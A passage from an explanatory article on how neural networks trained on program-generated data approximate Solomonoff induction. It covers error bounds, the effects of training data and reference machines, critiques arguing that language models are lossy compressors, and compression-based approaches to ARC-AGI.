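Suppose η is only 0.001 bits and w is 2⁻²⁰. The average penalty is at most 0.0007. For this environment, however, the bound on the total error rises from about 14 for the ideal predictor to about 1,170. (They add up the errors on both possible bits, which doubles the measure used earlier for Solomonoff's theorem.)

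The large penalty can actually occur. For example, one environment might always produce a beginning that the mixture produces with probability 2⁻²⁰. Changing the predictor to treat the 1,048 bits after this beginning as coin tosses adds at most 0.001 bits to the training loss, because training data almost never begin this way. But if the environment is deterministic, each of the 1,048 predictions has a squared error of 1/2, for a total of 524. Li and Teng prove that infinitely many computable environments allow a penalty of order η/w.

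Extra training data can strengthen the guarantee for chosen environments. If a family of tasks has a millionth of the prior weight, its guarantee contains about a million times η. If designers give the family 1 per cent of the training data, the factor falls to 100. Changing the reference machine can weaken the guarantee. If program lengths on two machines differ by up to 10 bits, training a network on one machine's programs and testing it on the other's can multiply η by as much as 4¹⁰, or about a million.

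These bounds assume that η is finite. A network trained on a limited number of sequences may give probability zero to something that never occurs in its training data, and η is then infinite. Li and Teng show that the expected average squared error still approaches a level set by the network's capacity and the quality of its training, and that the excess above that level shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences. The rate depends on the source and the length of the sequences, and the result does not cover test sequences longer than those in training.

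Critics question whether such networks approximate Solomonoff induction at all. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a 2018 finding by Tom Sterkenburg that no computable approximation of Solomonoff induction can keep any of its optimality properties. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that in *Learning Universal Predictors* the algorithmic structure comes from the programs that generate the data, while ordinary optimisation trains the network. On this view, good predictions show that the network has learned its training distribution. This is compatible with the 2024 result, which used a training distribution chosen to resemble the universal prior, but it makes success on ordinary data weak evidence of universal induction.

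Another approach looks for short descriptions directly. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) uses a neural network to approximate the best possible compressor for the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) observes that universal induction methods, including Levin's, have not led directly to practical training objectives for large networks. It proposes objectives for Transformers that reward short descriptions of the weights, and proves that the best achievable description approaches the optimal length as the network's resources grow. The proof applies to the best possible weights, which training still has to find.
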